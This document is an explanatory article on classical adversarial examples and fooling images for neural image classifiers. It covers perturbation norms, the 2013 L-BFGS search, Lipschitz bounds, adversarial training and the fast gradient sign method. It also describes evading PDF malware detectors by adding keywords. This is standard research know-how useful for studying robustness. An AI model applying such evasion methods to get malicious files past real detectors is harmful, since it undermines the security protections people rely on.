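# Classical adversarial examples in image classification

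## Image classifiers and the two ways of misleading them

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label for it, such as "panda" or "7". Since about 2012, the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled pictures rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

In 2013 and 2014, researchers found two kinds of image that make such networks fail. An adversarial example is a photograph that has been changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network, which labelled the original correctly, gives the altered version a wrong label. A fooling image is a picture that looks to a person like static or an abstract pattern, but that the network labels as a lion or a motorcycle, for example, with more than 99% confidence.

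These classifiers had low error for their time on ordinary pictures from outside their training set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They saw an apparent contradiction, because a network that generalises well should not fail on pictures that look the same as the ones it gets right.

### Pictures as points

A grey-scale picture of h by w pixels consists of h × w brightness values. A colour picture has three times as many, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the usual convention of scaling every value to between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). A picture with n values is then a vector x, a point in an n-dimensional cube, and changing the picture means moving the point. An ordinary image file stores each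 value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels numbered 0 to 255, so the smallest step it can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Most early experiments used three public image collections. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains 70,000 handwritten digits, all the same size and centred in the frame. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) contains 6,000 small colour photographs for each of ten classes, including frogs and ships. ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds.

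| Collection | Picture size | Values per picture (n) | Classes | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet (2012 competition set) | crops of 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.3 million |

The difference in difficulty shows in the error rates of two networks that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used for their experiments. LeNet, a small digit classifier, got 0.94% of MNIST digits wrong. Their copy of AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, put a wrong label first for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. (That copy takes slightly larger crops, 227 × 227, which makes 154,587 values; "about 150,000" covers both.)

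### From pixel values to a confidence

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one raw score z for each class, also known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the m scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

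pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top score rises from 2 to 5, its share becomes 0.98. The classifier returns the class with the largest share as its label, and that share is its confidence.

Confidence is a class's share of a total of 1, which the softmax function divides among the classes in the training set. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". For a picture that shows nothing, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) favors a nearly even split, which is about 0.1 per class on MNIST and 0.001 on ImageNet. A confidence of 99.99% on ImageNet is far above that. If the other 999 classes have equal scores going into the softmax, the winning class's score has to be about 16 higher.

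### The gradient with respect to the picture

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 0.67 in the correct label gives a loss of 0.4, and a confidence of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.4. The loss is written J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights, x for the picture and y for its correct label. Training lowers J by changing θ in small steps. Backpropagation finds these steps by working back through the layers from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much J would change with each weight.

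The same calculation works for the pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, held the weights of a trained network fixed and carried backpropagation all the way to the picture, which gave them a derivative for every value in it. They explain the idea with the simplest possible classifier, one in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, S(x) = w · x + b. There the size of each entry of w is the influence of that pixel on the score. In a deep network the score is a far more complicated function of the picture, but in the neighbourhood of a given picture x a linear function approximates it:

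S(x + r) ≈ S(x) + w · r

Here r is a small change to the picture and w is the gradient of S at x, called the input gradient. It has one entry for each value in the picture and takes a single backward pass to compute. The loss also has an input gradient, written ∇ₓJ. Moving a picture a short way along ∇ₓJ lowers the confidence in its correct label, while moving it along the gradient of another class's score raises that score. The approximation holds only near x, so a larger change requires recomputing the gradient along the way. The starting point can be a photograph or noise, so the same method can produce both kinds of misleading picture.

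### Adversarial examples and fooling images side by side

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to a picture x. An adversarial example starts from a real picture x that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = y, where y is the correct label. Its maker adds a perturbation r, an array with one entry per pixel value. The perturbation must be small, f(x + r) must differ from y, and every value of x + r must lie between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid picture.

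The change must be small enough that a person still sees y. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a tiny change to a picture does not alter what object it shows. The definition has hardly changed since. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes altered pictures that people still recognise as members of the original class, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a panda that looks identical before and after the change. None of these descriptions specifies a numerical limit, so experimenters have to choose how to measure the change and how much to allow, and these choices affect their results.

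A fooling image is any picture that the classifier assigns to some class with very high confidence, but in which a person recognises nothing of that class. Nguyen and colleagues report confidences of 99% and 99.99%. Because a fooling image has no original, its maker doesn't have to keep it close to one.

Goodfellow and colleagues connect fooling images with an older idea, the rubbish class. It consists of inputs, such as random noise, that a person would place in none of the categories and that a classifier should reject. Goodfellow and colleagues count an error when the classifier gives any class a confidence above 0.5 on such an input. A fooling image is thus a rubbish-class example that a classifier assigns to a class with near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues set out to find fooling images for classes chosen in advance, which is harder than finding images that the classifier assigns to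 some class, no matter which.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of reading-group slides, says that Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, while Nguyen and colleagues looked for the largest change that preserves it. This is a fair description of the results but a less accurate one of the method. Nguyen and colleagues started their searches from random pixel values or very simple patterns, rather than from a photograph, and kept whatever raised the confidence, without measuring distance at any point.

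Their diagram shows the difference on a map of pixel space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. The real photographs of a class may occupy only a small part of its region. On the map, an adversarial example sits close to a real photograph, just across the boundary, whereas a fooling image sits deep inside a region, far from every photograph in the training set.

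Adversarial examples and fooling images differ in how confident the classifier must be in its mistake. Two classes tie at the decision boundary, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label gives the wrong class barely more confidence than the right one. An attacker who wants a confident mistake has to perturb the image more. A fooling image is, by definition, classified with high confidence.

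Papers differ in what they call an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) allow that an attacker may craft one from noise, although their formal definition covers only altered real pictures. Carlini and Wagner use the term more strictly. They discuss sounds that a speech recogniser transcribes as a spoken command but that people do not hear as speech, and they decline to call these adversarial examples because the sounds resemble no original input. The stricter usage is more helpful because a picture made from scratch has no original against which to measure the size of a change.

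### How large is a change?

Three measures are in common use. For a perturbation r with entries r₁ to rₙ they are:

- the L2 size, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), which is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture;
- the L∞ size, the largest change to any single value, so that a limit of 0.03 permits every value to move by up to 0.03;
- the L0 size, the number of pixels that differ at all. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values has changed.

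If one pixel of an MNIST digit changes from black to white, the L0, L2 and L∞ sizes of the change are all 1. If each of the 784 pixels instead changes by 1/28, about 9 grey levels, the L2 size is still 1, but the L0 size is 784 and the L∞ size is 0.036. The L2 size therefore does not distinguish a single bright dot from a faint haze over the whole image.

Szegedy and colleagues report a fourth measure, the average distortion √((r₁² + … + rₙ²)/n), which is the root-mean-square change per value, or the L2 size divided by √n. For 64 adversarial examples against AlexNet it was 0.006508, or about 1.7 grey levels per value on a scale of 0 to 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so multiplying the distortion by √150,528, or about 388, gives an L2 size of about 2.5.

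L2 lengths from different datasets can be compared only after they are converted to an average (root-mean-square) change per value. A length of 1 means 9 grey levels per value on MNIST, but two thirds of a grey level on a 224 by 224 colour picture. This average doesn't show how the change is spread across the values. For example, a distortion of 0.0065 could come from a small change to every value, or from a change of about 17 grey levels in 1% of the values and none in the rest.

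Goodfellow and colleagues favour the L∞ size because of how images are stored. An 8-bit file discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation if every entry is smaller than that. This argument is sound for changes below the limit, but it doesn't establish which larger changes a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the measures matches human perception perfectly. For example, a photograph of grass shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to anyone but can be far from the original on all three measures.

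Experimenters use these sizes in two ways. Some search for the smallest r that produces a wrong label. Others set a maximum size and search within it for the r that most harms the classification. The second approach is used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that keep their correct label after the strongest known perturbation within the limit. Any attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed; a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

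### Aim and access

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The difference is considerable on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only change one dog breed to another. Szegedy and colleagues' targeted attack, by contrast, made AlexNet label every photograph in a varied group as an ostrich. Some targets are easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

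Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the classifier. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, though the architecture and weights are enough to compute an input gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the output, which may be a full list of confidences or just a label. Grey-box attacks lie in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case. The evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues needed only the confidences, so they were black-box, whereas methods that follow the input gradient are white-box.

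An attacker without access to the weights can also build the picture against a substitute network and then try it on the real one. When a picture built for one network also misleads another, this is called transfer.

### The founding papers

Deliberate evasion of classifiers predates all of this work. NIST dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with finding a gradient method against several kinds of classifier in 2013, independently of Szegedy and colleagues. The use of gradient ascent on an image's pixels to increase the activation of a chosen unit in a network dates to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009.

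In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues generated pictures that maximise a class score to see what a deep image classifier had learned. The same month, Szegedy and colleagues published their search for the smallest change to a picture that produces a chosen wrong label. In December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved unrecognisable pictures that networks label with near certainty. Later that month, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both failures to the networks' largely linear behaviour and made adversarial examples with a single gradient step.

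## The 2013 search for the smallest change

### Evasion before deep networks

The 2004 attacks on spam filters needed only a few well-chosen changes to a message and left it readable, as Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues published a more general attack, a gradient method that works on any two-class classifier whose score has a gradient.

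Such a classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the input has moved. The method takes small steps down the gradient of g, and if a step goes beyond the allowed distance, it returns to the nearest permitted point. It doesn't stop at the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a defender could undo a bare crossing by shifting the threshold slightly, so the attacker should push the score as low as the limit permits.

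They demonstrated the method on MNIST with a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat decision boundary, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Each step changed the picture by 10 grey levels in total, so 500 steps reached the limit of 5,000. The classifier mistook the altered 3 for a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled one. When they added a term that rewards similarity to real 7s, the result looked like a blend of the two digits.

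The main experiment used malicious PDF files, which the classifiers detected by counting keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing content tends to corrupt a file. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, and the attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only a substitute classifier trained on 100 files.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Their output is g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is the raw score, and the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g). When the network classifies a file as malicious with 99.9% confidence, this factor is about 0.001, so g is almost flat and gradient descent stalls after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues used the similarity term to move the file towards legitimate ones even where g is almost flat.

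### Fixing the label and minimising the change

Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the lowest score. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it. For a picture x with n pixel values and a target label l, their problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The solution x + r is the valid image closest to x that the classifier labels l. If x already has that label, r = 0.

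Szegedy and colleagues were testing the assumption that a network that has learned a picture should also give a high probability to the correct class for everything within some small distance of that picture. Many classifiers rely on this assumption, and most people took it for granted. Szegedy and colleagues accepted that networks might generalise in more surprising ways far from the training pictures.

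The problem is hard to solve directly because a label has no useful gradient. Changing a pixel slightly usually leaves the label the same, so it doesn't show which change to try next. Trying every combination is infeasible, since even choosing only "up" or "down" for each value of an ImageNet picture gives 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possibilities.

The shape of the regions also makes the search difficult. Optimisation is easy when a problem is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley, so going downhill always leads to the best answer. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, show that the search is non-convex even for a linear classifier. Their search accepts any wrong label, so the nearest way out of the correct region may lie in any of several directions. Choosing one target label makes the problem convex for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network.

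### The penalty and the optimiser

Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss that varies smoothly:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to class l, so minimising it moves the picture towards the target class. The term c|r| penalises distance from the original, and the constant c > 0 sets the balance between the two. The paper doesn't specify which length |r| denotes here, but Carlini and Wagner interpret the method as minimising the squared L2 length.

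With cross-entropy as the loss, this formulation also avoids the flat output that stopped Biggio and colleagues' descent. In the two-class case, the loss is −ln(1 − g), and its slope with respect to the raw score h is g, which is close to 1 when the network is most confident in the class the attacker wants it to reject.

To solve the problem, they used box-constrained L-BFGS (the limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno algorithm). Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature to set how far it steps. For an ImageNet picture, however, the full curvature matrix has 150,528² entries, or about 23 billion. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from its last few steps and how the gradient changed over each one. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Each step needs one forward pass for the loss and one backward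 pass for the input gradient. In their re-implementation, Tabacof and Valle kept 15 past steps in memory and allowed up to 150 iterations for each value of the constant.

Szegedy and colleagues state that this procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. This is true with two classes, because an image gets label l exactly when its loss is below ln 2, about 0.69. It is only approximately true with ten classes, because l may need a confidence of only 0.3 to come first in one picture and 0.49 in another. The loss of a deep network is not convex in either case, so the sizes of the perturbations they found are only upper limits on the smallest possible size.

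### Which value of c?

The procedure has to be repeated for different values of c. The paper asks for the minimum c > 0 for which the resulting picture gets the label l, which looks like a slip, because c multiplies the size of the perturbation. If c is close to zero, size is barely penalised, and the optimiser can make a large change to gain a little more confidence. As c grows, the perturbation shrinks, until at some point the picture no longer gets the target label.

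A short argument confirms this. Let r₁ be the best perturbation for c₁ and r₂ the best for a larger constant c₂, with losses L₁ and L₂. Since each is the best for its own constant,

c₁|r₁| + L₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + L₂ and c₂|r₂| + L₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + L₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so |r₂| ≤ |r₁|. A larger c therefore never gives a larger perturbation, provided the optimiser finds the true minimum each time. The smallest successful perturbation comes from the largest c for which the perturbation still succeeds.

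"Minimum" would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss instead, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's version. Their constant gives no perturbation when it is zero. They start from a tiny value and double it until the attack works. Then they repeatedly halve the interval between the last failure and the last success, starting from the previous perturbation each time to save time.

In other restatements, Carlini and Wagner ask for the c that gives the adversarial example at minimum distance, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes varying c until the search finds it. Both are correct, though neither mentions a direction. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, keep c as the weight on the perturbation's size but describe trying ever larger values until an adversarial example appears. This direction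 is wrong because a search that starts from a very small c would normally succeed at once and stop with a perturbation larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues report distortions small enough to suggest that their program searched in the right direction and only the description is wrong.

### What the search found

The search succeeded for every picture the authors tried on every network they studied. They state that they chose the published AlexNet "ostriches" at random and did not select the best ones afterwards. The perturbations average less than two grey levels per value, and the authors had to magnify them tenfold to make them visible on the page.

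"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also describes an attack on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned without labels from some 10 million YouTube images. The attack targeted a simple detector, trained on top of the network's last layer, that decides whether a picture contains a car. Small perturbations made the detector miss cars it had previously recognised. The paper gives no average distortion for this experiment, so the result shows that such perturbations exist for a very different kind of network, but not how small they can be.

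The table below gives the MNIST results, which are more detailed. Distortion is the average minimum needed to reduce a network's accuracy on its training digits to zero. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and its inner layer then serves as a set of features.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion | Grey levels per value |
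|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 26 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

The first three classifiers have no hidden layers, so adversarial examples do not require depth. High accuracy does not protect a classifier either. The networks with two hidden layers make less than a quarter as many test errors as the best linear classifier, yet changes of about the same size cause them to misclassify images. Heavier weight decay forced the search to make larger changes, but the most resistant classifier in the table gets one digit in five wrong without any attack.

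These changes are also far larger than those on AlexNet. An average change of 15 to 36 grey levels is visible on a clean black background. Tabacof and Valle also found that perturbations of digits were larger and easier to see than perturbations of photographs.

Replications give somewhat larger distortions. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) ran the L-BFGS search on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units and got an average distortion of 0.089 over 900 examples, compared with 0.065 for Szegedy and colleagues. For VGG16, an ImageNet network from 2014, the average over 112 examples was 0.0107, or about 2.7 grey levels. The training, the choice of targets and the point at which the optimiser stops can all affect these figures. A decade later, the search still worked on both datasets, and photographs still needed much smaller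 changes than digits.

### Random noise for comparison

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of this size would confuse the networks by adding Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

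The reading-group slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* give the noise level for this result as 0.1, which can't be right. In the paper's table, noise of 0.1 produced no errors in the two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, and an error rate of at most 18.3% in any of the six classifiers. Even at 0.3, the 200-unit network misclassified only 4.3% of the digits, although an optimised perturbation with an average distortion of 0.065 caused an error every time.

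The difference comes from the direction of the change. Noise with standard deviation σ moves a picture of n values a distance of about σ√n, but only about σ along any one chosen direction. A perturbation with average distortion δ that points straight at the decision boundary moves the picture δ√n towards it. On MNIST, √n is 28, so a distortion of 0.065 moves the picture 1.8 towards the boundary, whereas noise of 0.3 typically moves it 0.3 towards or away from the boundary.

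Szegedy and colleagues also tested the images built to fool one MNIST network on the other networks, which misclassified many of them too.

### How much can a network stretch a small change?

To look for the source of the instability, Szegedy and colleagues analysed the weights of AlexNet without reference to any particular picture. Their tool was the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A layer φₖ has Lipschitz constant Lₖ if Lₖ is the smallest number for which

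‖φₖ(u) − φₖ(v)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

A network applies its layers one after another, so the stretching factors multiply:

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖r‖

The factor for each layer is easy to bound. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two inputs further apart, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Any stretching therefore comes from the weights, and the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm.

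For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product, about 790,000, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux credit this as the first such bound for a neural network in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still derives the product of spectral norms as the standard bound.

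A small bound would rule out adversarial examples made with small perturbations. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 10 in raw score. To change the label, a perturbation r has to close that gap, but it can change the difference between two scores by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖. If L were 1, no perturbation with an L2 length below 7 could change the label. With L at 790,000, the guarantee covers only lengths up to about 0.00001, which is too short to be useful in practice.

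Szegedy and colleagues noted, however, that a large bound leaves instability possible but doesn't prove it. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 100 and the second by 0.01, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer can stretch some vector by a factor of 100, so the bound for the pair is 10,000. But together they return the original numbers, so their true constant is 1.

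Something similar happens in real networks. Scaman and Virmaux explain that the product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions, each activation layer between two weight matrices reduces the true figure by a factor of about π, which would come to roughly 3,000 over the seven gaps between AlexNet's eight layers. Their refined method lowered the bound for a copy of AlexNet from 36 million to 5.5 million. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

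Measurements on photographs are far lower still. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined only the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, for which the product bound is 2,510. They computed the steepest possible response very close to each of 500 ImageNet photographs. The largest value was 1.44, about 1,700 times smaller than the bound. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the outputs never differed by more than 0.0073 times the distance between the inputs.

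Those last two figures are consistent because the network responds strongly only to small changes in particular directions, which differ from one photograph to another. Pairs of ordinary photographs are far apart but almost never differ along these directions. Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs along their steepest directions and found that changes with an L2 length on the order of 1,000, on the scale of 0 to 255, altered the label. That is roughly 2.5 grey levels per value, not far from what Szegedy and colleagues' search needed, although the steepest direction does not depend on which label the attacker wants.

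An attack therefore depends on the slope near the picture, and a global constant gives very little information about that slope. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* made this objection in 2014. Later work has tightened the bound by restricting it to a neighbourhood. For small perturbations, *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) obtains limits well below the product of norms on networks that include AlexNet.

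### Pockets, and the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested how a network could do well on new pictures even if nearly every one had an adversarial example close to it. They proposed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which a random sample around a picture would almost never hit. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. A test set would then contain practically no adversarial examples, even though an optimiser could find one near almost every picture in it.

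This explanation would reconcile the two observations, because test error is an average over naturally occurring pictures and so isn't affected by errors on pictures that never occur naturally. It also fits the noise experiment, in which random changes several times larger than the optimised ones did little harm.

However, the comparison with rational numbers fails if taken literally, because the scores of these networks are continuous functions of the pixel values. If the correct class scores higher than every other class at x, it also does so throughout some small ball around x, and that ball contains no errors. Likewise, an adversarial example that lies beyond the decision boundary has a ball around it in which every picture gets the same wrong label. Rational numbers have no such neighbourhoods, since every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. Continuity still allows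 the weaker hypothesis that regions of error are very thin but lie close to almost every picture.

The paper doesn't measure how thin these pockets are, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how often adversarial examples occur. Later experiments count against the idea that the pockets are rare. Tabacof and Valle, for example, found that noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation to remove the wrong label from every adversarial image.

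### Training on adversarial examples

If the pockets are blind spots left by the training data, an obvious remedy is to add pictures from those pockets to the data. Computer vision already had a similar practice called hard-negative mining, which involves finding examples the model gets badly wrong and training on more of them.

Szegedy and colleagues used adversarial examples to train an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced a random part of it with newly generated ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size gets about 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

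Training on perturbed pictures alone brought no improvement. The gain appeared only when the researchers also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each hidden layer and used them to train the layers above, with a separate pool for every layer. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than examples for the input.

On the 10,000 test digits, the drop in error rate from 1.6% to 1.2% means about 40 fewer mistakes. The advantage over dropout is only about ten mistakes, which could easily be chance. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary digits, not resistance to attack. A new search against the retrained network might have succeeded just as easily, and *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* raised the possibility that the training merely moves the adversarial examples elsewhere.

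The other obstacle was computing time. Each adversarial example takes many passes through the network for each value of c, and the pool needs new examples as the weights change. Serban and colleagues judge that L-BFGS is so slow that this kind of training is almost impossible on large datasets.

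## The linear explanation and the one-step gradient-sign method

Unlike the idea of thin pockets of error, the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a quicker way to find adversarial examples than the L-BFGS search. If a network behaves much like a linear classifier, a single gradient calculation should be enough to make an adversarial example.

### Many small changes add up

Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, w · x. A perturbation η changes the score to

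w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The term w · η is a sum of n products wᵢηᵢ, and each product is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each positive weight with +1 and each negative weight with −1. If m is the average size of a weight, the score rises by

w · η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

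An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, each pixel adds 0.025 to the score, for a total of 19.6. If the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, a shift of 19.6 is enough to go from 99.99% confidence in one class to 99.99% confidence in the other.

If every pixel instead goes up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum of 784 random terms of ±0.025 has a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. Both perturbations have an L∞ size of 0.25 and an L2 size of 7, but the aligned one moves the score 28 times as far. This ratio is εmn divided by εm√n, or √n, which is about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Unequal weights make the ratio somewhat smaller, about 0.8√n if they are normally distributed.

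A linear classifier responds to the part of a picture that lines up with its weights, even if the rest is much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. The argument doesn't depend on hidden layers, so it also applies to the simple linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues had fooled.

### Are larger pictures easier to attack?

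The shift εmn grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, n, only if the average weight size, m, stays the same as pictures get larger, and in practice it doesn't. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that networks start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the scores from growing with the number of inputs. Substituting m = 1/√n gives a shift of ε√n.

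They proved that this square-root growth holds at the start of training for most common feedforward networks. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a convolutional network at each size. As image size increased, accuracy on images without adversarial perturbations stayed the same, but the total size of the input gradient's entries grew as √n and the networks became easier to fool.

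In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the original score w · x grows with n just as the change w · η does, so the ratio between the two stays constant. They tested a linear classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s at 28 pixels a side and again after enlarging them to 200. At both sizes, an average change of about 0.16 per pixel made the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits.

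Both results can be right. When a picture is enlarged, a linear classifier can divide each old weight among the new pixels that carry the same information. The average weight m is then inversely proportional to n, so εmn does not change. Ordinary training evidently doesn't make convolutional networks do this. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained their networks on perturbed pictures, the growth with picture size weakened and eventually disappeared. Having many inputs therefore makes large shifts possible, but training determines how large they are.

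### One step up the loss

For a deep network, the input gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss close to a given picture:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The gradient now plays the part of w. Under the same limit of ε per value, the perturbation that raises this approximate loss the most is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM. It takes one forward and one backward pass. The attacker then keeps only the signs of the gradient, multiplies them by ε, adds the result to the picture and clips any value that falls outside the permitted range.

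If the gradient for a picture with three values is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.062. The last value changes as much as the first, although it contributes only a twenty-fifth as much to the rise. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker who leaves one value alone can't change another by more. An L2 limit applies to the perturbation's overall length, so a smaller change to one value allows a larger change to another. The best perturbation under an L2 limit is the gradient scaled to the permitted length.

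Unlike the 2013 search, FGSM fixes the size of the change and pushes the picture away from its correct label, without checking whether the label actually changes. A targeted version, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used on ImageNet, moves down the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

They often chose the label that the network considered least likely for the picture.

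FGSM takes a step of fixed size, sometimes a large one, so its success depends on the linear approximation holding over that distance. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold because engineers design networks to be nearly linear, which makes them easier to train. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is linear on either side of zero. A maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is linear until a different sum becomes the largest. Sigmoid units flatten at both ends, but designers tune them to operate mostly in the nearly linear middle.

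### The panda and the error rates

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the figure, which gives a confidence of 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The step size was ε = 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, so each value moved by about one grey level.

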